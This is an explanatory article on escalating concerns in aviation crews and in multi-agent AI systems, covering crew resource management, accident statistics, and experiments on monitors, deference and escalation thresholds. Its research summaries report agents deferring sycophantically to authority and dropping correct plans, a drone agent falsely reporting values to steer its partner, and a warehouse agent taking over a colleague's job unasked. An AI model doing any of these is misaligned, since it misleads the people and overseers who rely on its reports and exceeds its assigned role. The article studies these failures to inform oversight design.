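# How AI monitors and junior agents escalate concerns to more authoritative agents and humans

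## Why a correct warning can fail to change a decision

Escalation means stating a concern more strongly, taking it to a higher authority or taking protective action when the previous step has not resolved it. Airline crews and medical teams use it, and developers now build it into systems of AI agents, which are language-model programs that carry out tasks with software tools. It starts with a monitor, which is a person, program or AI agent assigned to watch another's decisions and report problems. A challenge is a monitor's statement to the decision-maker that a decision appears wrong or unsafe.

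Teams need a practice for escalating concerns because they sometimes fail even though one member has the information that would have prevented the failure. That member lacks the authority to decide, and the information doesn't change the decision of the person who has it. The monitor may say nothing, or only hint. It may read out a number that nobody interprets, or object plainly and give up when refused. Commercial aviation has had accidents involving each of these failures, and has spent decades turning the remedy into procedure. With AI agents, it is again an open question how much of that remedy must be procedure and how much can be left to a competent monitor's judgement.

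### From two accidents to a training programme

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing on the runway, and the two collided, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*. IHI's *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, a teaching transcript, recounts that the KLM flight engineer asked during the take-off roll whether the other aircraft was clear. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues write that the captain cut off this doubt and decided too early.

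In the second accident, on 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault, then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the cockpit conversation in its *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979).

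Everyone in the DC-8 crew had the fuel figures. About 26 minutes before the crash, they read 5,000 pounds from the gauges, and the aircraft was burning roughly 220 pounds a minute, which left some 23 minutes of flight. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* notes that none of them ever related the fuel and the rate of use to the time they needed to reach the airport. The flight engineer did warn that another fifteen minutes would run them low. Later he reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", meaning 3,000 pounds, and the captain replied with an instruction about the fuel pumps at touchdown. The captain had evidently heard him but did not conclude that he should land now, and no one had told him so. NTSB found that the first officer's comments were "not given in a positive or direct tone" until after an engine had failed.

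United's operations manual already required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, so that he understood the situation and could act. The flight engineer therefore had a duty to speak that evening, but he had no set fuel level at which he had to do so, no prescribed wording, and no further step to take once the captain carried on. The Board asked for assertiveness training to be part of the standard curriculum for all cockpit and cabin crew.

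That training grew into crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to use all available information and people and to question one another's actions. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United became the first airline to adopt CRM in 1981. A NASA simulator study from the same period provided some evidence for the idea. According to a textbook quoted by the pilot and writer Albright, researchers put 18 airline crews through several emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator and traced most of the errors to poor coordination and fewer to gaps in technical knowledge. Crews that exchanged more information about the state of the flight made fewer errors with engines, fuel and instruments. The study was small and this finding is a correlation, so better crews may simply talk more.

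Early crew resource management (CRM) courses were poorly received. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the courses borrowed from business-school seminars and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. It was hard to show that changes in attitude in the classroom affected behaviour on the flight deck. Over about two decades, airlines shifted to teaching behaviour that an instructor could observe. In one routine, called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot states an intended action before taking it, a colleague checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. This gives the colleague a set moment to object, instead of having to find one. CRM training later became a regulatory requirement in the United States.

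### The authority gradient

The authority gradient is the difference in rank or perceived expertise between whoever makes the decision and whoever notices the problem. It was steep at Portland, where the captain had far more flying time than either colleague. The FAA suggests that this made his colleagues more likely to rely on his decisions and less likely to question them openly.

An authority gradient can also be reversed, with the senior person deferring to the junior one. Albright describes a Northwest Airlines captain who returned in 1990 after a long absence and relied on a first officer who had exaggerated his own record. The captain had largely stopped making decisions, and their aircraft ended up on an active runway in fog at Detroit, where another jet struck it.

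Albright would keep a slight authority gradient in the captain's favour, although many texts conclude that it should be flat. The crew would expect to be heard, and the captain would have the final say, especially when time is short. He argues that equal responsibility tends to become nobody's responsibility. He describes two colleagues who voted on every cockpit decision and landed in Africa without enough fuel for the next leg, because each had assumed that the other had arranged it. This is one pilot's experience and not a measurement, but the point applies to any escalation procedure. A challenge has to reach someone with the authority to settle it, and a team that abolishes rank to make speaking up easier may have no such person.

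### What the accident files show

The largest count of failed challenges comes from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It covers 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that the Board had given a major investigation and in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. The Board's analysts identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures.

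These lapses usually involved serious mistakes. In 53 of the 70 cases, the Board had already cited the uncorrected mistake as a cause of the accident, and in another 12 the mistake had contributed to it.

Crews failed to challenge at least 28 of 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing an unstable approach to the runway, compared with 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as missing a checklist item. The Board offers two explanations. The first is that questioning a decision can seem like a challenge to the captain personally, while a forgotten switch is indisputable. The second is that 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act, with no obvious moment to object, so the monitor waits and hopes the captain will correct the problem. At Portland, for example, probably no single minute of circling stood out as the time to speak up.

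The Board acknowledges that it could not tell, for any of the 70 failures, whether the monitor had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. This is a serious gap in the study, because an escalation procedure can help when a monitor keeps quiet but does little when the monitor never noticed the error. The sample also consists entirely of crashes and one serious incident. It leaves out every flight on which a challenge worked, so 31 in 37 is not the rate at which challenges fail.

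GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, arrived at a much lower count. It examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995, attributed about 30 percent of them partly to pilot performance, and judged that crews had misapplied CRM in at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents. The two figures probably differ mainly because the Board recorded any mistake that a colleague let pass, while GAO asked whether the crew had used CRM correctly. By either count the problem recurred, even after airlines had begun to train crews against it. Before the 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it.

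A monitor can voice a concern and still fail to change the decision. Flight Safety Foundation reports that one first officer asked her captain whether she should go around, that is, break off the landing and try again. She later explained that the question was her way of saying she wanted to, "without stepping on toes". Plainer wording might have helped. At Houston in 1996, another first officer did request a go-around, but the captain refused and the first officer did not press further. The request was clear, but the first officer lacked a next step after the refusal. The two-challenge rule supplies one by requiring stronger action once a monitor has voiced a concern twice.

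The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), sent to the FAA that February, called for mandatory crew resource management (CRM) training and for simulator sessions in which crews practise challenging errors. It allowed for the flying pilot to make mistakes on purpose, so that the other pilot would be certain to have an error to challenge. It also said that captains should practise receiving challenges as well as giving them.

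### Automation as a member of the crew

In 2018, Shively and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University proposed extending crew resource management (CRM) to automation. They reasoned that software can now suggest courses of action and monitor the pilot's actions, so designers should treat it as a teammate with its own duties.

Communication would have to run both ways. The automation should be able to question a plan, offer a hypothesis and state how confident it is. The pilot should be able to tell it things its sensors and databases miss. When a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot may have information the software lacks about the hospitals near each possible diversion airport.

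The second element is the "working agreement", a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities that people settle in advance and can invoke quickly in flight. For example, it might let the automation follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, then require it to get the human's confirmation before continuing. A program that suggested a new route every time the wind shifted would overwhelm the pilot, so the agreement can also restrict suggestions to cases where the difference in cost or risk passes a threshold. The people who write the agreement therefore make most of the decisions about when the automation should alert the pilot, and they have more time to think but know less about the particular flight.

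The proposal leaves open how automation would give a metaphorical "touch on the shoulder" to a human who is not listening. People in a cockpit change their tone, use a standard phrase or reach across and touch a colleague. Shively and colleagues expect only some of these methods to carry over to machines, and they call for more research. They do not test their concept in an experiment. They also assume that automation, unlike a junior pilot, will not be afraid to speak up. Later experiments on deference in language-model agents cast doubt on that assumption.

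### Challenge, deferral and override

The NASA proposal gives automation several powers that are easy to confuse. When the automation alerts the pilot to a problem with the present course, it is challenging the pilot, who still makes the decision. When it reaches a hazard on a route it has been flying by itself and asks for confirmation, it is deferring, because it is unsure and hands over a decision that had been its own. When it overrides, it takes the decision away from whoever holds it. Shively and colleagues consider this only for extreme cases, such as when the pilot is incapacitated or has strayed far from the flight plan without a plausible explanation. The automation might then contact air traffic control or the airline or, as a last resort, take control of the aircraft.

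The distinction between challenging, deferring and overriding matters because mistakes in each have different consequences. A mistaken challenge uses up some attention, and a needless deferral holds up the work until someone answers. A mistaken override replaces a sound decision with a bad one, possibly with nobody left in a position to object. An agent that is good at one may not be good at another. Deferral begins with an agent's doubt about its own next step, while a challenge requires some confidence that somebody else, usually somebody senior, is wrong. An assistant that asks for help whenever it is unsure might still fail to challenge a superior's error.

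### The five parts of an escalation procedure

An escalation procedure has five parts. The trigger is the condition that obliges or permits the monitor to speak. The script is what the monitor says and in what order. The clock sets how long the monitor waits for an answer and how often it repeats the challenge. The last step is what the monitor may do once it has made all its challenges, such as pausing the work, taking control or going to a higher authority. The receiver is the person or agent who must answer. United's 1978 rule named the captain as the receiver and had a loose trigger, "safe practices". Its only clock was the word "immediately", which set the timing of the first remark but not of a second. It had no script and no last step.

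Suppose an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results, is clearing unused storage for an online shop. It issues a command to delete a database whose name ends in "old". A monitoring agent inspects each command before it runs, and finds that the shop saved a customer's order to this database four minutes ago.

Any irreversible deletion of data that changed within the past day triggers a challenge from the monitor, so it does not have to judge whether the orchestrator knows better. Following its script, the monitor gives the evidence, the consequence and a request: the shop is still saving orders here, the deletion will destroy them, please hold the command and check the shop's settings. The orchestrator replies that the database is obsolete and that it will proceed. Since this does not address the evidence, the monitor repeats the challenge in stronger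 terms and holds the command for sixty seconds while it waits for an answer. When no answer comes, the monitor takes its last step, which is to suspend the orchestrator's permission to delete and send the evidence to the engineer on call. She is now the receiver, and the monitor's override lasts only until she decides whether to cancel the command or release it.

Someone had to choose all of those settings beforehand, and the choices can be wrong. If the orchestrator had overwritten the orders with blank records instead of deleting them, a trigger that covers only deletion would not have fired, and saving the orders would have depended on whether the monitor objected without it.

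## Why subordinates stay silent: people and AI agents

Airline crew members often keep quiet about concerns when no rule requires them to speak, even when lives are at stake. Language-model agents can do the same, although they have no career to protect, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea why.

### Silence among airline crews

In an early flight simulator test, Harper and colleagues had captains feign subtle incapacitation at a set point during the final approach, in poor weather and visibility (*Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, 1971). In about a quarter of the runs, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take control. Subtle incapacitation is harder to recognise than a collapse. The first officer had to realise that something was wrong, judge it serious and take control from the captain. The crash count doesn't show which of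 these steps the first officers failed to take.

For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 captains, first officers, pursers and flight attendants at a European airline. Respondents reported speaking up in only about half of the situations that called for it. Their reasons for silence included fear of damaging a working relationship, fear of punishment and a belief that speaking up would change nothing. Respondents could only recall problems they had noticed, so the figure excludes cases where they stayed silent because they missed the problem.

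Rank can also affect a subordinate's judgement. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre et al., 2022) examined how captains influence the decisions of young and inexperienced first officers. A first officer who has come to agree with the captain has no objection to voice, so encouraging them to speak up would probably achieve little.

### Three causes of silence

Subordinates may fail to notice a problem with a decision. They may notice the problem but change their minds after learning what a senior colleague thinks. Or they may still believe the decision is wrong but not say so.

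A monitor may stay silent because it missed a problem, because it changed its mind after hearing a senior's judgement, or because it withheld a concern. These cases look alike from the outside, which is why the NTSB could not separate missed errors from withheld ones in its accident files, but they need different remedies. A monitor that fails to notice problems needs better information, or a threshold that a program checks for it. One that tends to change its mind could record its own judgement before hearing the senior's. A duty to speak helps mainly when the monitor is withholding a concern.

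With language models, researchers can rerun the same case with one sentence changed, or measure a model's internal activity while it answers. Both methods help tell the causes apart, although few experiments separate all three.

### A senior clinician agent and its auditor

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a pipeline of five agents that plans a patient's treatment. Each agent speaks once and passes its output along:

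1. A data agent adds risk scores to the patient's record.
2. A guideline agent applies current clinical guidelines and arrives at the correct treatment, Plan A.
3. A senior clinician agent, whose prompt gives it strong biases, recommends Plan B, which seems safe but is wrong.
4. An auditor checks for allergies, absolute contraindications and dosing errors.
5. A summarising agent issues the final plan.

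When the researchers told the auditor and the summarising agent nothing about the clinician's standing, all ten runs ended in Plan A. In ten more runs, they described the clinician to both agents as highly experienced and added that authorities can be wrong. All ten ended in Plan B, with both agents supporting it. The guideline agent produced the correct plan every time, so the necessary information was always in the pipeline.

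The published transcripts concern a man with severe pneumonia. Without the authority cue, the summarising agent objected to treating him with ciprofloxacin alone, citing 15 percent local resistance to that class of antibiotic and guidelines that call for a combination. With the cue, it acknowledged the same guidelines but recommended ciprofloxacin alone. It declared very high confidence and cited "my experience in similar contexts", although nothing in its role had given it such experience.

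In that transcript, at least, the agent had noticed the guideline, since it wrote it down. The most likely explanation is that it changed its mind, but the text alone doesn't rule out that some part of the model's processing still favoured Plan A while it wrote up the clinician's choice.

Huang and colleagues also formally define excessive deference. Let P(a) be the probability, on the evidence alone, that action a is the right one, and let w(a) be the extra weight an authority's endorsement adds. The agent picks the action with the largest product w(a) × P(a). Its deference is excessive when this action differs from the one with the largest P(a) and leads to a worse result.

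Suppose the evidence gives Plan A a probability of 0.7 and Plan B 0.3, and only Plan B has a senior endorsement. The choice changes to Plan B only if the endorsement's weight exceeds 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. This may be why the experiment produced either zero errors or ten. If the cases are similar, a cue strong enough to change the choice in one will change it in nearly all of them.

The auditor's part in this is harder to interpret. Its instructions limited it to procedural checks and told it not to introduce new clinical reasoning, so it could find no allergy or dosing error and pass Plan B without neglecting its duty. However, it had the same instructions in the runs without the cue, where it supported Plan A, so the instructions alone cannot explain the switch. Neither the auditor nor the summarising agent had a duty to report a conflict between the plan and the guidelines, or anyone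 to report it to.

Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic. Ten matching runs support that claim, but only for this pipeline, these prompts and the unnamed model they tested. The more useful finding for a developer is that the reminder that authorities can be wrong made no visible difference.

### How authority changes an answer

Training is one likely source of deference in AI agents, which have no salary or reputation to lose. Developers train models on human writing, in which people often defer to experts, and then adjust them using human ratings, which can reward agreement. The resulting tendency to agree with someone at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

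Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, followed the process through twelve-turn conversations. They paired an agent labelled "General Public" with one given an authoritative label, such as Judge, Supervisor or Expert, and had them discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. The researchers chose a task that rarely has a correct answer because, on a factual question, the agents might agree simply because both found the right answer.

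Each agent also scored the two texts at set points, and the researchers kept these scores out of the conversation. They then calculated how often the general agent's preference matched the preference the authoritative agent held after its first remark. They did this for the general agent's preference before the authoritative agent had spoken, and for its preferences at turns 4, 8 and 12.

With GPT-4o and an Expert as the partner, agreement on 80 comparisons rose from 70 percent to 76.3 percent by the fourth turn and was the same at the twelfth. With DeepSeek R1 on a different set of 60, it rose from 91.7 percent to 100 percent. GPT-4o's rise was smaller partly because its authoritative agents gave both texts equal scores in 12 to 45 percent of cases, and the general agents did not adopt those neutral judgments. When Choi and colleagues excluded those cases, GPT-4o's agreement rose by about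 29 to 36 points, depending on the kind of authority. Formal offices, such as Judge and Foreman, had less influence than roles that suggest expertise or personal standing.

They attribute the effect mainly to the authoritative agents being more persistent. Those agents held their positions while the general agents were flexible, so the conversation tended to end with agreement on the authoritative agent's original position. A monitor may likewise give up a sound objection because a superior keeps repeating a decision, even if the superior never answers the objection.

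The general agent's scores were never shared in the conversation, so the change in them suggests a change of mind more than politeness. But some convergence is normal when two agents discuss a question, and without a correct answer to compare against, the experiment can show which agent yields but not that yielding made the decision worse.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) examined the internals of three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). They took medical licensing questions that a model had answered correctly and added a line saying that someone favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer the same but changed whether that person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

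The models switched answers more often when the person giving the hint had a higher rank. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15 percent for Llama, 29 percent for Qwen and 34 percent for Gemma, while the first-year student's identical hint had almost no effect. The paper reports roughly 60 percent accuracy without a hint, which is hard to reconcile with its use of questions the models had already answered correctly, so the ordering by rank is more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

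A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers looked for where the switch happened using a logit lens, which estimates the answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer. In Gemma, the hint made no measurable difference before layer 28, where the probability of the correct answer fell sharply and that of the physician's answer rose sharply. The switch came at layer 29 in Qwen and layer 17 in Llama. Joswin and colleagues describe this as a late layer, although Llama's switch comes about halfway through its 32 layers.

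They also trained classifiers to identify the correct answer from a model's internal activity, using activity recorded when the model had seen no hint. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the classifiers were evidently picking up the hinted answer instead.

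Joswin and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that authority erases the correct answer from the model. A classifier trained only on activity without hints could miss information that the hint had moved elsewhere. The medical knowledge also survived in one of their own examples. Asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, Gemma worked out the right physiology with or without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning, so the hint had changed the step from reasoning to answer. A checker that compared the reasoning with the answer would have caught the mistake.

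Deference in these models seems to depend on the content of each question, which makes it hard to remove with a general adjustment, such as switching off one internal signal. The researchers measured how a physician's hint altered a model's activity, then added that alteration to the same question without the hint. This reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the answer changes the hint had caused. An alteration averaged over many questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no better than a random one.

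### Instructions that have gone out of date

Subordinates can obey a superior who is not present. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents would keep following an instruction after new events had made it outdated. In their trading pipeline, an analyst agent interprets the news, a planner decides what to do and an execution agent places the order. The agents' first objective was to protect the user's capital, and their second was to follow the user's opening instruction.

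In one scenario, the user puts 90 percent of the money into a company called TechCorp and forbids selling the shares. TechCorp's chief executive then resigns over an accounting scandal, the share price falls, a rating agency advises selling, and the exchange halts trading. In the other scenario, the user buys shares in a biotech firm because of a takeover rumour, which later news disproves.

Only one of the twelve runs changed course early. Of the six runs with the ban on selling, four never sold and one sold late. All six takeover runs sold, but only after the price had crashed.

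The researchers trace part of the failure to the analyst agent, which sometimes classed bad news as neutral or even positive. In those runs, the instruction appears to have distorted the analyst's report to the planner, which limited what the planner could notice. A rule requiring the planner to speak up would have helped little unless the planner also saw the original news.

The experiment's definition of success is a problem because it counts selling as adapting and continued holding as rigidity. The user had explicitly forbidden sales, so an agent that sold was overriding the user. An agent that kept the shares and told the user that the ban was now destroying the capital it was meant to protect would have challenged the instruction properly, but the experiment would still have recorded a failure. Huang and colleagues identify requests for clarification or confirmation as the missing escalation,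 but they scored this test by the trades.

In another experiment, they did measure how often agents asked for clarification. They wrote four requests that were ambiguous or mistaken, such as a trip to "Springfield" with no state given. By their count, GPT-4o working alone recognised the problem in all four. They then placed the same model in pipelines, where one agent interprets the request and others make bookings or place trades. They ran each request three times, and no agent asked the user a question, so the travel planner picked a Springfield itself.

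Asking the user would have been deferral rather than a challenge, but the comparison still shows that a model in a subordinate role may not use an ability it has. The prompts did not mention clarification, and the booking agents had to return a formatted reservation, which left no obvious place for a question. The outputs do not show whether the agents noticed the ambiguity and carried on, or never looked for it once they had a narrow task.

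### Holding back without fear

An experimenter must know what an agent knows to show that it is withholding information. Huang and colleagues make this possible in a simulation with two exploration drones. One drone sees the true value of every square on a map and tells its partner the values of the assigned squares, which the partner cannot check. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

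In eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which could steer the partner away from the best squares and leave them for the drone that could see the map.

The partner here is an equal, so this is not silence in front of a superior. The researchers also did not run a version without the individual score, and some of the false values may be ordinary mistakes. Still, the result suggests that an agent can withhold what it knows without anything like fear if honest reporting would hurt another of its goals. Shively and colleagues assumed that automation would not be afraid to speak up. That may be true, but its reports could still be unreliable. For instance, a monitor that developers reward for finishing tasks quickly would have a reason to leave out a concern that stops the work.

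### Flat and hierarchical teams

If rank distorts judgement, one response is to remove it. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared flat and hierarchical teams of AI agents, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The flat teams had three, five or seven agents, who answered a question independently, read one another's answers, revised their own over two to four rounds and then voted. The hierarchical teams had a leader who instructed each subordinate, collected the answers and made the final decision, even against the majority. The larger hierarchical teams also had two managers between the leader and the subordinates.

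The teams answered questions about common sense, strategy and social situations, and classified posts for hate speech. Flat teams scored higher than hierarchical teams in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. With Qwen, for example, flat teams got 85 percent of the common-sense questions right, compared with 75 percent for hierarchical teams. When each task was tested separately, the advantage was statistically significant only for common sense and strategy.

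Muralidharan and colleagues report an average advantage of 5.26 points, but the accuracies they list for each model and task imply about 8, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

It is less clear that rank caused the difference. A vote combines several complete attempts at the question, so individual agents' errors can cancel out, whereas a leader's decision depends on one agent's reading of answers already shaped by the instructions it gave the others. To isolate the effect of rank, the experiment would have needed to keep the decision method the same and change only the agents' rank.

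The comparison also provides little evidence about silence, because subordinates in the hierarchical teams always returned an answer. Any failures came from the instructions they received or from how the leader used their replies. Voting works well for a quiz question with fixed options, but it is less suited to stopping a command that is about to run. In that situation someone must have the authority to decide, as Albright argued for cockpits.

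### How far small models and role-play generalise

As of late 2026, all of these models are well behind the most capable ones. Joswin et al. and Muralidharan et al. used models with under 10 billion parameters, partly because such models can be inspected and easily compared. A point in the network where one of these small models defers to a physician may have no counterpart in a much larger model.

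Larger models do not necessarily defer less. Joswin and colleagues cite earlier work in which sycophancy increased with model size. Comparisons by Huang and colleagues suggest that capability has separate effects on noticing a problem and on staying in an assigned role. GPT-4o was better at noticing ambiguous requests than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, which recognised only one of the four when working alone. Huang and colleagues also simulated a warehouse in which a packing agent lost points while it waited for a slower colleague to fetch items. GPT-4o mini stayed in its role in all ten runs, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the colleague's job in nine of ten. A model that departs from its role this readily might be quicker both to object to a bad decision and to act without permission.

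Because these experiments use role-play, it is also uncertain how well their results apply to working systems. An agent in them is senior because a prompt describes it as senior or a label like "Judge" implies it. In a working system, an orchestrator may also decide which tasks a monitor receives and what information it sees, which could make deference worse than the experiments suggest. An explicit instruction to challenge the orchestrator could reduce deference, but none of these experiments gave a subordinate such an instruction.

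Personas can also affect performance even when they convey no rank. When Muralidharan and colleagues gave agents an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, the accuracy of flat teams fell by an average of 1.35 points. Part of an apparent authority effect could therefore come from adding a persona to the prompt. This objection applies less to the experiment with graded medical hints, because every version contained a persona and only its rank changed.

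Another limitation of both the clinical pipeline and the medical hints is that the authority was always wrong. Outside the laboratory, a board-certified physician is usually a better guide than a first-year student, and an agent that weighed their opinions equally would make more mistakes. These experiments measure the harm from deference when the senior party is wrong, but not the benefit when the senior party is right. The ten wrong plans in ten runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often a clinical pipeline would fail in use, because that also depends on how often its senior agent is wrong.

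## The trigger: when a monitor must speak

If rank can change what a subordinate thinks or stop it from speaking up, one remedy is to decide in advance which situations require a challenge. The trigger can be a measurement that passes a set limit, such as an aircraft's rate of descent, or the monitor's own sense that something is wrong.

### Measured limits and felt concerns

The clearest numerical triggers in aviation apply to landing. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that crews have the aircraft stable by 1,000 feet above the airport when flying on instruments, and by 500 feet in good visibility. An aircraft is stable if, among other things, its speed is between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it is sinking no faster than 1,000 feet per minute unless the crew has briefed for a steeper approach.

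The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) advises airlines to define the deviations that call for intervention, the callouts they require and the conditions for taking over control. A callout is a short, standard announcement, such as "1-dot high" when the aircraft is above its glide path. A monitoring pilot who sees a sink rate of 1,300 feet per minute doesn't have to work out whether the captain has a good reason for it before calling it out. A callout is also less personal than questioning the captain's decision. The NTSB thought that the personal nature of such questioning was one reason crews let so many bad decisions pass.

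A trigger based on measured limits misses problems that nobody thought to measure. It also misses a landing approach that is close to every limit but crosses none. On one flight that researchers observed, air traffic control reported that braking on the runway was only fair. Neither pilot commented or recalculated the landing distance, and no instrument reading would have prompted them to.

Pilots also miss triggers that do exist. For a study by NASA (2010), an experienced airline pilot sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, including 211 omitted callouts. Crews caught only 18 percent of the deviations, according to the researchers' summary for Flight Safety Foundation, and in eight cases they continued an unstable approach past the point where the rules required them to abandon it. When monitoring, first officers caught 12.1 percent of the captain's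 deviations, while captains caught 27.9 percent of the first officer's. Rank therefore seems to matter even where procedures are detailed, although the observer could not tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or kept quiet about it. Many of the deviations were minor, and NASA estimates that crews deviated in well under one percent of their opportunities to do so.

Crews caught most wrong entries on the autopilot panel but rarely caught poor contingency planning. This fits the idea that people challenge an error more readily when the right answer is definite. It isn't the whole explanation, because crews also caught few mistakes in using checklists, where the right answer is usually written down.

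A required callout can also become a habit. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes an MD-82 that crashed after its first officer called out the correct flap setting for take-off when the flaps were not set. A program that compares the flap position with the required setting would prevent this failure, but it would still depend on a working sensor and a sensible limit.

A trigger based on felt concern can cover problems that nobody listed. The FAA, for example, tells the monitoring pilot to call out "any perceived or potential deviations" from the intended flight path. The weakness of this trigger is that it depends on who is watching. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model adopt three personas to judge 125 actions proposed by a coding agent. The cautious persona considered 45 of them safe to run without approval, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement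 among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas. But if monitors are told only to "speak up when concerned", one could challenge a command that another lets pass.

### A threshold from costs

To set a limit on sink rate, someone has to weigh the downsides in advance. Where no such limit exists, a monitor can make a similar judgement from three quantities: its confidence p that an action is right, the harm W that a wrong action would do, and the burden R of a review.

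If the action goes ahead without review, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. A review costs R whether the action was right or wrong. The monitor should therefore escalate when

(1 − p)W > R

Dividing by W and rearranging gives

p < 1 − R/W

Suppose a wrong action costs $100 and a review costs $5. The confidence threshold for going ahead without review is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, going ahead has an expected cost of $10, so the monitor should request the review. At 0.97, the expected cost is only $3, so the monitor should let the action proceed. The threshold would rise to 0.995 if a wrong action cost $1,000 and fall to 0.5 if it cost $10.

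This rule can require a monitor to speak even when it thinks the decision-maker is probably right. A first officer who is 90 percent sure of the captain's decision would normally say nothing, but with these stakes, the rule requires the officer to speak up once their doubt reaches 5 percent.

The rule assumes that the monitor's confidence is calibrated, meaning that actions it rates at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount. A monitor that is overconfident by ten points will rate an action at 98 percent when the true figure is 88 percent. It then lets the action through with an expected loss of 12, compared with 5 for a review.

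Rank can distort the calculation. If a senior agent's endorsement raises p too far, the monitor will stay silent even though it is following the rule correctly.

The rule also assumes that the cost of review and the harm from a wrong action are known. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies this kind of rule to content moderation, calculates the cost of review as the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. The harm from a wrong action is usually harder to estimate, especially when it is rare and irreversible, and the threshold depends on it just as much.

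Finally, the simple version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected loss from escalating is R + (1 − q)W, and the threshold becomes q − R/W. With a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so it makes sense to escalate less often.

### The thresholds that models already apply

A language model that can either act or ask for help has some threshold for asking, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models. They studied deferral, but a monitor deciding whether to challenge faces the same trade-off.

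The models predicted recorded human choices in four main settings: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

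The researchers measured how often each model escalated at different stated accuracies. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

The predicted accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or escalate was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, so both acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. The threshold was 91 percent for GPT-5-nano and 92 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. For two other models, the fitted line put the threshold above 100 percent, which means they would probably escalate most cases even with a perfect prediction rule. Caution did not consistently increase or decrease with model size. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, at 81 percent, while the larger GPT-5 model had a lower threshold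 than the smaller one.

These prompts did not say how bad a mistake would be relative to asking for help, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a developer who swapped one model for another could unknowingly change how often the system asks for help. A single threshold also only roughly summarizes a model's behavior, since several models did not escalate steadily less as accuracy rose.

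To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, the researchers removed the stated accuracy, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent against an actual 78, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its estimate was as much as 38 points too low on one type of loan case and as much as 27 points too high on one type of comment.

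The researchers then tried to move the thresholds of two models. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75 percent, and turned on extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that ratio.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
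| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

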